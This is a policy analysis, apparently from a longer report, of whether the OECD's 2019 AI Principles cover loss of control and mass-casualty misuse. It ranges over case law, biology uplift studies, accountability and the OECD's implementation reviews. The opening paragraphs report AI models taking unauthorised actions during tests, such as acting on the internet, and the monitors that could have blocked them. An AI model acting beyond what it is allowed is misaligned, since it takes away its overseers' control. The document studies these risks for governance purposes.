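Under Principle 1.2(b), the companies needed some way to step in, because the models worked for hours without any human input. Anthropic already had an automated check in one of its products that could block risky actions. It later ran this check on the records and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic did not use the check in hacking tests because it would have flagged so much of the intended activity. A company could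 defend that choice under the 2019 wording, because safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context".

A decision during the training of Mythos 5 shows how uncertain the "state of art" can be. Anthropic had early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible instead of forcing its way through. It trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between runs, and staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. At the time, it had little evidence that they worked, so they were not clearly part of the state of the art. The 2019 wording would therefore probably not have required them, even though they were available and would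 probably have helped.

### The verdict on each reading

On the narrow reading, the 2019 wording covers the parts of these incidents that look like ordinary engineering failures, such as the open connection and the unwatched logs. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, so that coverage would have been enough in this case, but it would not always be. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. The narrow reading would help even less if a model behaved well in every test and then pursued a different goal in use, since a search for familiar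 product defects would find nothing to fix.

The broad reading seems the better one, and it covers loss of control, which the Bletchley Declaration later addressed as "unintended issues of control". A system that its operators cannot stop does not function appropriately, whether the cause is a configuration error or a goal that arose in training. On this reading the system fails the principles, but its developer has no duty that matches the danger. A developer could train and release a model that no known method can reliably control, apply the best methods available, and still argue that it had fully complied with the principles. A government could reply that a risk nobody knows how to manage is unreasonable by definition, so the developer should wait. That would be a sensible rule, but the government would have to add it to the 2019 text.

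## Could it cover the use of AI to cause mass casualties?

When someone uses AI to cause mass casualties, the system may work as its developer intended, and the danger comes from the user. The closest wording in the 2019 principles is "foreseeable use or misuse", in Principle 1.4(a). But in product safety, "misuse" usually means carelessness or a predictable mistake, which doesn't describe a planned terrorist attack.

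### Does "misuse" include crime?

European product rules suggest that it does not. The European Commission's "Blue Guide" to those rules, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), tells inspectors to check products under conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Manufacturers have to consider how an average user would behave, but they need not expect people to disregard the lawful conditions of use. A biological attack is neither lawful nor readily predictable, since hardly any user would attempt one.

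A Louisiana statute quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* is similarly limited to the uses that a manufacturer should reasonably expect of "ordinary persons". According to the magazine's commentary, any such limit poses a practical difficulty because a jury decides what was foreseeable only after something has gone wrong.

American courts have sometimes disagreed about whether companies should have foreseen terrorism. In 1993 terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued three companies whose fertiliser products the bombers had used. The products were not defective or dangerous in themselves, according to Quimbee's summary of the case, *Port Authority of New York & New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp*. The appeals court ruled for the manufacturers in 1999. Judge Roth wrote for the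 court in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* that they had no duty to stop bombers from turning the products into explosives.

A federal court in New York took a different view in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). The defendants, who included airlines, airport security companies and Boeing, argued that they could not reasonably have anticipated the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the court let claims go ahead on behalf of people killed on the ground. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the general type of harm has to be foreseeable, but the specific way it happens does not.

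The two cases differ partly in how much control the companies had. A fertiliser maker loses track of a sack once a customer buys it, while an airline can screen every passenger. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is more like the airline, because it can refuse requests and close accounts. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is more like the fertiliser maker. This comparison awkwardly implies that a developer could reduce its responsibility by giving up control. Principle 1.4(c) partly prevents that by requiring risk management in "each phase" of the lifecycle, including the period before publication, when the developer still has full control.

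A developer also could not avoid responsibility by choosing not to test its model for dangerous abilities. In *Indian Brand Farms Inc v Novartis Crop Protection Inc*, a dispute about farmers who had mixed a pesticide with fungicides, a US appeals court applied an "objective test" of foreseeability. The court asked what a reasonable manufacturer would have expected, regardless of whether this manufacturer knew of earlier misuse.

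The OECD did not restrict misuse to lawful behaviour or ordinary people. Nor does *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, which defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable human behaviour, lawful or not. In its 2019 book, the OECD expected malicious use of AI to increase as the technology became cheaper. One of its examples of an intentional human rights violation was using AI to find political dissidents, which is typically something a state does. The OECD was therefore already considering deliberate abuse before it added the words "intentional misuse" in May 2024. It is less clear that governments in 2019 would have called a mass-casualty attack foreseeable.

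### Attacks on AI systems and attacks with them

A criminal can attack an AI system or use one to attack something else. Someone who corrupts a model's training data is attacking the system. If someone uses a model to write thousands of convincing fraudulent emails, the system is a tool and may be working perfectly. The words "robust" and "secure" in Principle 1.4 fit attacks on a system well, but a government would have to rely on "safe" and "misuse" to cover attacks carried out with one.

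A hostile state might steal a model from a laboratory and then use it to develop a weapon. The theft is a security failure, so Principle 1.4 covers it even on the narrow reading.

In its 2019 book, the OECD treated the malicious use of AI mainly as a matter of digital security, which it defined in terms of harm to technology and data. It expected attackers to use AI to find software flaws and to automate spear phishing, in which fraudulent messages are tailored to one target. It reported that 71% of cyberattacks in 2017 began with such messages. The OECD warned that more people would be able to carry out "more sophisticated attacks of potentially larger magnitude". Some of these could kill, as in the book's example of someone taking over an implanted medical device, though that would endanger one patient at a time.

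The book's sections on security and safety do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the references for its policy chapter include no title about them. The book presents biology mostly as a field that AI will help. It describes how AI could detect disease outbreaks early and how one company used it in research on Ebola treatments. It also describes a robot in Wales that ran cycles of experiments on its own, and automated laboratories to which biologists can send samples from elsewhere. The policy questions it raises about AI in science include patents, academic citations, and access to data and training. It does not ask what a malicious customer might do with an automated laboratory. Military spending on AI was outside the book's scope.

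The OECD's account of malicious use cited a report with a wider scope. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) covered threats to digital, physical and political security, including attacks with drones. Jack Clark of OpenAI co-wrote it and was an invited member of the OECD's group of experts, so the group could have heard about physical attacks. But the OECD may have left out biological weapons simply because the language models of early 2019 struggled to stay coherent over a few pages, and nobody could have relied on one for advice in a laboratory.

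### When a correct answer is the problem

In one hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model and a second company, the deployer, offers it to the public in an app. A person planning a biological attack asks it questions over several weeks. The model answers correctly, the attack succeeds, and the people who die have never used the app.

Principle 1.4(a) requires AI systems to function appropriately and not to pose unreasonable safety risk. A model that poses such a risk therefore falls short of the standard, even if the developer could argue that it "functioned appropriately" because it answered questions accurately.

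Principle 1.4 also does not exclude victims who never used the product, although consumer law might. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) confirm that the rules cover chatbots, but they define a safe product by the health and safety of consumers. The OECD did not specify whose safety the principle protects. Its 2019 definition of stakeholders includes people whom AI systems affect "directly or indirectly", which would include the victims of an attack.

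| 2019 clause | Developer | Deployer | Attacker, if an AI actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2(a), rule of law and human rights | Respect them | Respect them | Respect them, and so abandon the attack |
| 1.2(b), safeguards | Arguably, train the model to refuse | Arguably, monitor for suspicious use | Nothing realistic |
| 1.3, transparency | Explain the model in general terms | Tell users they are dealing with AI | Nothing relevant |
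| 1.4(a), safety | A standard for the model, with no one named | The same | The same |
| 1.4(b), traceability | Keep records of data and training decisions | Keep records of use | Keep records of the attacker's own use |
| 1.4(c), risk management | Test for dangerous abilities and limit access | Screen customers and requests | Manage the very risk the attacker wants to create |
| 1.5, accountability | Answer for the above | Answer for the above | Answer for the above |

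The last column has some basis in the OECD definition of AI actors, which includes individuals who "deploy or operate AI". Someone typing questions into an app is probably just a user. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer is operating it, and someone who retrains it to remove its refusals is also building a model. Calling that person an AI actor will not stop the attack, and it could help the original developer, which might argue that responsibility had passed to the new operator. The better answer is that duties under the principles depend on each actor's role, so the new operator's duties do not cancel the developer's.

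For the developer, the outcome depends mostly on the word "unreasonable". Vaccine researchers need many of the same answers about viruses as an attacker would. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that the model makes a successful attack possible, and that the attack would kill a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. A filter that halved the chance would save 50 lives a year on average, which would probably justify turning away thousands of legitimate questions. If the chance were one in ten million, the same filter would save an average of one life every 20 years, and a university could fairly object to it.

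No record of past attacks can settle which figure is closer. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the London School of Economics' repository, proposes adjusting requirements to the severity and uncertainty of a risk. This would give a regulator some basis for acting without a reliable probability. The OECD gave governments no comparable rule in 2019.

### The advice to share "AI knowledge"

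Some of the advice to governments in Section 2 seems to conflict with keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Under Principle 2.2, governments should foster "mechanisms for sharing AI knowledge", and under Principle 2.5(b), they should work together internationally to encourage such sharing. The OECD defined AI knowledge as the skills and resources needed to understand and take part in the AI lifecycle, including data, code, algorithms, models and know-how. A government that helped publish a highly capable biology model, along with the code to adapt it, could say it was following this advice.

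There is no exception for dangerous capabilities, though both clauses include the words "as appropriate", which leave room for one without specifying when it would apply. Principle 2.2 also mentions "safe" sharing, but only of data. In the 2019 book, the OECD acknowledged "potential national security risks" from sharing data but did not extend the point to models.

The strongest limit in the text is at the start of Section 2, where governments agreed to follow the advice "consistent with the principles in section 1". Publishing a model that posed an unreasonable safety risk would conflict with Principle 1.4, so safety should prevail. The G20 AI Principles also favour safety, because the G20 "supports" the safety principle but only "takes note of" the advice to share. But under either text, a government would first have to decide that the risk was unreasonable.

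Openness has advantages for safety. The OECD noted that publishing AI tools lets other people help find and fix bugs. Independent researchers can study a published model without asking its developer for permission, and a small public health laboratory can use one to look for treatments or track an outbreak. "AI knowledge" also includes governance and best practices, so the same advice encourages developers to share methods for testing and safeguarding models. A general ban on sharing would slow this work.

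These benefits justify sharing most AI knowledge, but they do not apply equally to everything in the definition. A developer can publish a safety test while keeping its most dangerous model on its own servers. If it discovers a mistake, it can add a filter to a model it hosts, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The idea of treating some models differently already existed in 2019. Brundage and colleagues had recommended rethinking how openly researchers publish in areas of special concern, and in February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it worried about misuse. The OECD governments adopted the principles' advice on sharing three months later.

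### How much current models help

Whether an attack with AI is foreseeable, and whether the risk is unreasonable, depends partly on how much models can help an untrained person. Models now do very well on written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

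Testing a model alone does not measure how much it helps a person. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to security, some with access to language models and others with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models' safeguards seemed to hinder them little, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could also be used for harm.

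The results were much weaker in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or four or five people in each. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

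The laboratory trial is the most relevant of the three studies, because an attacker has to do more than answer questions. It is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62. Developers have since released much stronger models. A trained biologist might also get more out of the models tested than the beginners in the trial did.

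Developers already treat this kind of misuse as a possibility. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Groups with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for groups with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help. Under an objective test, a competitor would now find it hard to argue that no reasonable developer would have thought of the danger.

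### The result on each reading

On the narrow reading, the 2019 wording does not cover the use of AI to cause mass casualties, because the product has no defect, the user is a criminal, and the OECD's examples of malicious use mostly concern computers and data. Developers would still have to protect their models against theft and tampering, which would stop some attackers, but not one who misused a model through an ordinary account.

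The broad reading covers the use of AI to cause mass casualties, and again seems to fit the words better, because the OECD set no limit on the motive behind misuse or on the number of victims. On that reading, the original wording now requires more of developers in practice than it did in 2019. In 2019 a developer could honestly have said that it did not foresee a language model helping with a biological attack. Now it would have to test for that danger and, if the risk was unreasonable, add safeguards or limit access. A government that wanted a developer to keep a model off the internet altogether could argue that safety takes priority over sharing.

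## Whom did the accountability principle hold responsible, and did anyone check?

Principle 1.5 of the OECD Recommendation, as first adopted, is a single sentence, and the G20 AI Principles repeat it. AI actors should be accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems" and for complying with Principles 1.1 to 1.4. The extent of each actor's accountability depends on its role, the context and the state of the art.

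Under the accountability principle, a developer that trains a model, a company that offers it in an app and a hospital that uses the app are all accountable as AI actors. The OECD did not rank them or name anyone they must answer to.

The first half of the sentence covers loss of control. In mass-casualty misuse, the model may be functioning properly, so a government would have to rely on the second half, which brings in the safety standard of Principle 1.4. If "safety" is read broadly, the developer is accountable in both cases.

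### What the OECD meant by accountability

The OECD's explanatory web page, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, distinguishes accountability from liability and responsibility. Liability means adverse legal consequences, while responsibility can simply mean that someone caused an outcome. Accountability is an ethical or other expectation that guides what organisations do and lets them explain their decisions. After a bad outcome, they are also expected to act to get a better one next time, but a company could meet these expectations without compensating anyone.

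In its 2019 book, the OECD said policymakers need accountability mechanisms. These should identify the party responsible for a particular recommendation or decision, correct the decision before anyone acts on it, and let people challenge it afterwards, and possibly the system that produced it.

These mechanisms work well for a refused loan. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a low score because it has mixed up two people's records. A loan officer can check the file before the refusal goes out. If the officer misses the mistake, the applicant knows which bank to complain to and can ask for the reasons. The bank can then grant the loan a month late, which undoes most of the harm, and correct the model before it wrongly refuses many more people.

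The OECD noted that private companies in transport, finance and healthcare often face formal accountability mechanisms because governments regulate those sectors heavily. It expected companies in other sectors to rely more on technical approaches to transparency and accountability. In 2019 almost no law dealt specifically with training a general-purpose model, so developers of the most capable systems faced few formal accountability mechanisms.

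### Why this fits a catastrophe badly

In the earlier example, a person plans a biological attack with help from a model in an app. Nobody can correct the model's answers before the attacker acts on them unless the deployer has set up a way to catch those answers, and an appeal afterwards cannot undo the deaths.

Legal liability goes further than accountability in the OECD's sense, but it is limited by what the developer can pay. If an attack killed a million people and a court valued each life at $5 million, the damages would be $5 trillion. A developer worth $500 billion could pay at most a tenth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no more financial reason to prevent the attack than if the harm were a tenth as large.

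Investigators would also struggle to identify the decision that mattered. The attacker might have asked hundreds of questions over several weeks, most of them harmless on their own, and also consulted textbooks. The OECD warned in 2019 that a machine-learning system may produce a specific result only under conditions that may not be repeatable. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control after thousands of steps would pose a similar problem.

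A refused applicant can complain, but the victims of a mass-casualty attack may be dead, and their families may live in countries where the developer has no office. The OECD recognised part of this difficulty when it noted that claimants under human rights law generally have to show standing in a particular jurisdiction. It added that this law deals better with substantial harm to a few people than with minor harm to many, but it did not discuss substantial harm to very many people.

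Finally, accountability is hard to assign when several parties share the work. When the OECD discussed who could make autonomous machines safer, it listed users, manufacturers, software producers, designers, infrastructure providers and data analytics companies. After an attack, the deployer could argue that it had relied on the developer's tests, and the developer could reply that only the deployer saw the suspicious conversations. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, calls for a continuous chain of human responsibility from the first steps of design to the system's results. Principle 1.5 divides accountability by role but has no rule for closing the gaps between roles.

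One answer is to hold each party accountable for the risks it can control. Before release, that would make the developer of a general-purpose model mainly accountable. The OECD's book reported a similar proposal for driverless cars, under which someone who was only a passenger could not be at fault. This is a sensible interpretation of "based on their roles", and it anticipates the Bletchley Declaration, which gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety. But a government applying the 2019 text would have had to reach this interpretation on its own.

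### What accountability could do beforehand

The OECD intended accountability to apply before harm occurs as well as after. In the 2019 text, Principle 1.4 included duties to keep records and to manage risks at every phase of the lifecycle, and Principle 1.5 made AI actors accountable for respecting Principle 1.4. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* states that actors need to manage risks from planning and design onwards to be accountable. When the OECD moved both duties into Principle 1.5 in 2024, it also called for co-operation between AI actors, their suppliers and their users, which could help with the gaps between roles.

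This can change what a developer does before release. Suppose a company requires a named executive to sign a statement of which dangerous abilities its staff tested for, what they found and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The executive knows that a board, a court or a parliamentary committee may later read it, and so has a reason to ask for another test now, even if no law requires one.

The weakness is that nobody had a right to read the statement. Under Principle 1.4(b), records should enable "responses to inquiry", but the OECD did not specify who could inquire. An expert group advising the European Commission was clearer about timing. In its 2019 guidelines, quoted in PANELFIT's *Accountability*, the group wanted mechanisms to ensure accountability "both before and after" AI systems were developed, deployed and used. The OECD governments could have used similar words, although these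 don't specify who would do the checking either.

Four requirements that would have made advance accountability more reliable are missing from the 2019 text:

- Outside testing: a developer may test its own model and judge the results itself. The OECD's explanatory page mentions "conducting or allowing auditing where justified", without specifying who decides when an audit is justified.
- Incident reports: a developer may keep full records of a dangerous failure and send them to no one. When the OECD later began tracking AI incidents, it started from press reports because many other incidents never become public.
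- Danger thresholds: no ability and no level of risk obliges a developer to pause, add safeguards or warn a government.
- A named regulator: governments do not have to appoint anyone to examine the records. Spain announced a supervisory agency for AI in December 2022, and the Netherlands has an algorithm unit inside its data protection authority, but the principles required neither.

Expecting all this from one sentence of a non-binding text would be unfair. The OECD governments acknowledged in the preamble that countries might need to develop "new approaches", and some later laws include reporting and audit duties. But until a government passed such a law, each developer could decide for itself how well it had met Principle 1.5.

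### How the OECD tracked the principles

The OECD Council told its digital policy committee to monitor how governments implemented the principles. In Principle 2.5, governments also agreed to encourage comparable metrics of "AI research, development and deployment". Such metrics measure how much AI a country produces and uses, not how often that AI fails dangerously.

The first review, *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), covered only the five recommendations to governments, so it did not assess Principle 1.5 or the safety standard in 1.4. It drew on 24 case studies, which officials and other experts presented at online meetings, and on a database of policies from more than 60 countries. Only a few governments, including Canada, Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, had published annual reports or done similar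 work to evaluate their AI strategies.

The second review, *The State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles Four Years On* (2023), gave examples for all ten principles and took stock of the initiatives that countries had reported by May 2023, such as national strategies, ethics frameworks and new regulations. The OECD had catalogued more than 50 national strategies, whereas only Canada, Finland and Japan had one in 2017, according to ComplexDiscovery's *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain*. This is good evidence that governments had become interested in AI, but it does not show whether any system had become safer.

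The 2024 report to the Council, which the OECD wrote before revising the principles, had the widest scope. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the 46 adherents and the European Union. Officials in each country supply the entries and are invited to update them twice a year.

The OECD reported evidence of progress on all ten principles. It gave totals for some of them, including about 400 initiatives on the digital ecosystem and more than 300 on inclusive growth and well-being, but none for safety or accountability. For accountability (Principle 1.5), it listed examples instead. One was Korea's self-assessment checklist, a kind of tool that may help a careful company but does little to restrain a careless one. Others were guidance on AI in the public sector from France, Portugal, Norway and the United Kingdom, and the documentation that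 the EU's AI Act would require.

Some governments told the OECD that they had trouble turning such general principles into practical measures. The OECD also observed that ways of monitoring and evaluating national strategies were "still rare".

### An outside check

One researcher had already looked for those evaluations. In *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Aaronson went through everything that 62 governments had reported to the OECD's website by August 2022. There were 814 initiatives, of which four were duplicates and about 30 were blank. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of the remaining 780. Aaronson followed up each claim:

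| What Aaronson found | Number of initiatives |
|---|---|
| An evaluation | 4 |
| An evaluation in progress, with no methodology | 3 |
| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| A report instead of an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government site without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document that she could not have translated | 1 |

So there was evidence that governments had evaluated about 0.5% of their initiatives. Aaronson judged the four evaluations useful and credible but not completely independent, and she found no public sign that the OECD had used them to identify best practices.

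The OECD replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. That is a reasonable defence of a two-year-old programme, although Aaronson pointed out that some of the initiatives had started decades earlier. The defence also does not explain why governments claimed 27 evaluations and linked to none of them.

Aaronson's findings also cast doubt on the totals in the OECD's reports. She found two entries for Australian doctoral scholarships in AI, but the government's industry website listed only one programme. A simple count also treats a scholarship scheme as equal to a law on dangerous systems.

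### Did anyone measure extreme risk?

None of these reviews measured catastrophic risk. Aaronson asked whether governments checked that their programmes worked, and even a perfect evaluation of a scholarship scheme would provide no information about loss of control over AI. The OECD mainly counted and described policies.

The 2024 report came closest, in a questionnaire the OECD had sent to government delegates in December 2023. The OECD asked them to choose the top five risks of generative AI from a list. It reported that most adherents saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks, followed by bias and risks to safety, but only seven respondents had answered. When asked about policy priorities, governments also mentioned people's safety and aligning AI systems' objectives with human values. One government wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against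 the risks of frontier AI.

The 2024 report discussed the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, citing the debate at the Bletchley summit, as a reason to add a clause on overriding and decommissioning systems. The OECD did not examine whether developers could already override or decommission theirs.

Five years without an AI catastrophe would not have settled the matter either. Even if the risk were 1% a year, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 95%. Reviewers would have had to measure precautions instead, such as how many developers tested before release whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, or how many governments had the power to stop a release.

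The next official review may not come until May 2029. The May 2024 version of the principles requires the OECD committee to report again within five years of that revision, and at least every ten years after that.

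## Why did the 2019 principles not name catastrophic risk when other texts did?

When the OECD Council adopted its principles in May 2019, other groups had already included catastrophic AI risks in similar documents. One of the OECD's own experts had also told the organisation that people need to shut down AI systems they can no longer control. The drafters therefore had wording available.

### The texts that named extreme risks

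In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on extreme risks from technology, brought academics and industry leaders together at Asilomar, in California. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says the organisers first collected views on how to manage AI and then tried to distil them into principles. The result was the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,300 other people have signed.

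Principle 21 of the Asilomar AI Principles calls for planning and mitigation of AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or long-term future. Expected impact is usually the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people would deserve as much effort as the certain death of 10,000. The OECD principles had no such rule. Applying the Asilomar rule still requires estimating a probability, but a developer who follows it can't ignore a risk just because it is unlikely.

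The same list includes an ordinary safety principle, that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", which is close to the OECD's later wording. The Asilomar group evidently did not think this was enough, because it added separate principles on catastrophic risks and on systems that improve or copy themselves. People who wanted to cover catastrophes in those years tended to say so, which is some evidence that governments intended the narrow reading of "safety" in the OECD principles.

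The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came from civil society. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, had set up The Public Voice to involve the public in internet policy. Most of the 12 guidelines concern decisions about individuals, in areas such as credit, employment and criminal sentencing. The last requires an institution to terminate an AI system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The explanatory memorandum adds that a project should not go ahead if an assessment reveals substantial risks, and the OECD's 2019 text includes neither duty.

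A weakness of the duty to terminate is that people may be unable to switch off a system they cannot control. The duty works best when they have lost only part of their control, for example when operators cannot correct a system's behaviour but can still cut its power. For a greater loss of control, the developer would need a duty to build and test a reliable off switch beforehand.

While the OECD's experts were at work, a group of 52 experts known as AI HLEG was advising the European Commission. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018, had a section on "potential longer-term concerns". One was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, that could improve itself without supervision and drift away from human values. The draft accepted that the probability might be very low but argued that the possible harm was large enough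 to justify research into the risk. It also reported that the section was "highly controversial" and that the group had not agreed on it.

The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, reports that the specific examples moved to a footnote, which records that some members took them seriously while "many others consider this unrealistic".

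The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) appeared on 25 May, three days after the OECD vote. They encourage "continuous research" on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists the bodies behind them: the academy, two leading universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

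A committee of experts advising China's government published principles three weeks later, on 17 June. In DigiChina's translation (*Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*, 2019), the equivalent clause is about "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". It keeps the commitment to research but drops the words AGI and superintelligence.

Two United Nations texts show what governments were willing to write. In November 2019 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, adopted 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider the risk that terrorists will get hold of them. Two years later the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation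 on the Ethics of AI. Under the Recommendation, a person should make the final decision where the effects may be irreversible or a matter of life and death, but it has no clause on advanced AI that escapes human control.

| Text | Who agreed it | On loss of control | On mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | researchers and others, as individuals | strict controls on self-improving systems | only as part of "catastrophic or existential risks" |
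| Universal Guidelines, 2018 | campaign groups and individual experts | duty to terminate | not named |
| EU experts' final guidelines, 2019 | 52 appointed experts | a paragraph and a footnote | autonomous weapons only |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | institutes, universities and companies | research on AGI and superintelligence | not named |
| UN principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | governments | people remain responsible for using the weapons | terrorists acquiring the weapons |
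| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | governments | a person makes life-and-death decisions | not named |

None of the governments in the table wrote about AGI or existential risk. They named a terrorist threat only in a discussion of weapons, where every delegation was already familiar with the subject.

### How common was the omission?

Researchers who compared AI guidelines at the time found that most were like the OECD's. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) examined 21 of them, including the OECD Recommendation as first adopted. Accountability and privacy each appeared in 17, safety or cybersecurity in 15, and human oversight in 12. Hagendorff found none that discussed malevolent AGI or existential threats, and called this the most striking omission.

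Hagendorff's count of zero is too low. His sample included the Asilomar and Beijing texts, which both name such risks. He did not count isolated mentions, except in guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. These two texts have only 646 and 766 words, so their mentions should count. The sample also included the 441-word OpenAI Charter, which is mainly about how to develop AGI safely. At least three of the 21 guidelines, or 14%, therefore dealt with the subject, which is still a small minority. None of the three was a government text.

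In the published version, Hagendorff covered 22 guidelines. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, 73% of them mentioned safety and cybersecurity and 77% mentioned accountability, so a general reference to safety was normal.

Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 documents in a January 2020 paper, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. They found growing agreement on eight themes, none of which was catastrophic risk. One theme, human control of technology, appeared in 69% of the documents, according to a summary republished by ECWA USA, but it meant that a person should be able to review important decisions. The researchers placed planning for long-term effects under another theme, professional responsibility, which relies on the integrity of the people who build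 AI.

Commentators in 2019 also noted that the OECD text was ordinary. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) called it "bland", likened it to almost every other government document on AI, and credited the Beijing drafters with acknowledging AGI and superintelligence. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, found "no major difference" between the EU and OECD guidelines, although the EU's were clearer and more detailed. Because so many texts left out catastrophic risk, an explanation specific to the OECD is probably incomplete.

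### What the OECD's experts had heard

Marc Rotenberg, then head of EPIC, was a member of the OECD's expert group. On 19 November 2018, while the group was still working, he spoke at an OECD strategy meeting in Paris. *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation* (Rotenberg, 2018) described the Universal Guidelines and mentioned the need "to terminate systems over which it is no longer possible to maintain human control".

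The OECD's official civil society council had also planned to propose the guidelines as a reference for OECD policy, according to CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). EPIC (2019) reported that Rotenberg called for a "bold" framework at another OECD event in March, two months before the vote. By then more than 250 experts and 60 associations had endorsed the guidelines.

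But termination was not his priority. He gave it half a sentence in November and said that perhaps the most important guideline was the ban on governments giving each citizen a single general-purpose score. The OECD adopted neither guideline. Its Principle 1.2 does refer to a "capacity for human determination", and the Universal Guidelines include a "Right to Human Determination". "Human determination" is an unusual enough phrase that the OECD may have taken it from the Guidelines, though neither text proves it. If so, the OECD used the guideline about reviewing individual decisions but left out the one about ending a system.

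### Why the drafters left it out

The OECD documented its goals for the principles more fully than its reasons for leaving out particular proposals. Each of the usual explanations therefore combines a documented fact with an inference about how that fact affected the principles.

The OECD's members created it to promote growth and trade, and the expert group's task was to find principles that would foster trust in AI and its adoption. The OECD wrote in its background note that the finished text "preserves economic incentives to innovate". *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation from October 2018 (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), shows how staff saw the subject during the drafting. It divides the policy issues into those that influence adoption, such as access to data and skills, and those that concern consequences, such as jobs, fairness and trust. Safety is one of eight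 items under trust.

It seems reasonable to infer that this mandate kept catastrophic risk out of the principles, because a group whose job is to encourage people to use a technology has little reason to begin with the ways it could cause mass deaths. But the mandate cannot have ruled the subject out, since the OECD later set up a project on existential risks without changing its economic purpose. An economic body also has good reasons to care about a disaster that would destroy much of the world's economy.

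The near-term focus is also documented, but for the OECD's 2019 book on AI rather than for the principles. Perset and Nishigata used the phrase "present and near-term" for the book when it was still planned, and the OECD repeated the phrase when the book came out. Perset and Nishigata listed the principles as a separate project, but the same staff supported both and the book drew on the expert group's discussions, so the principles probably had the same focus.

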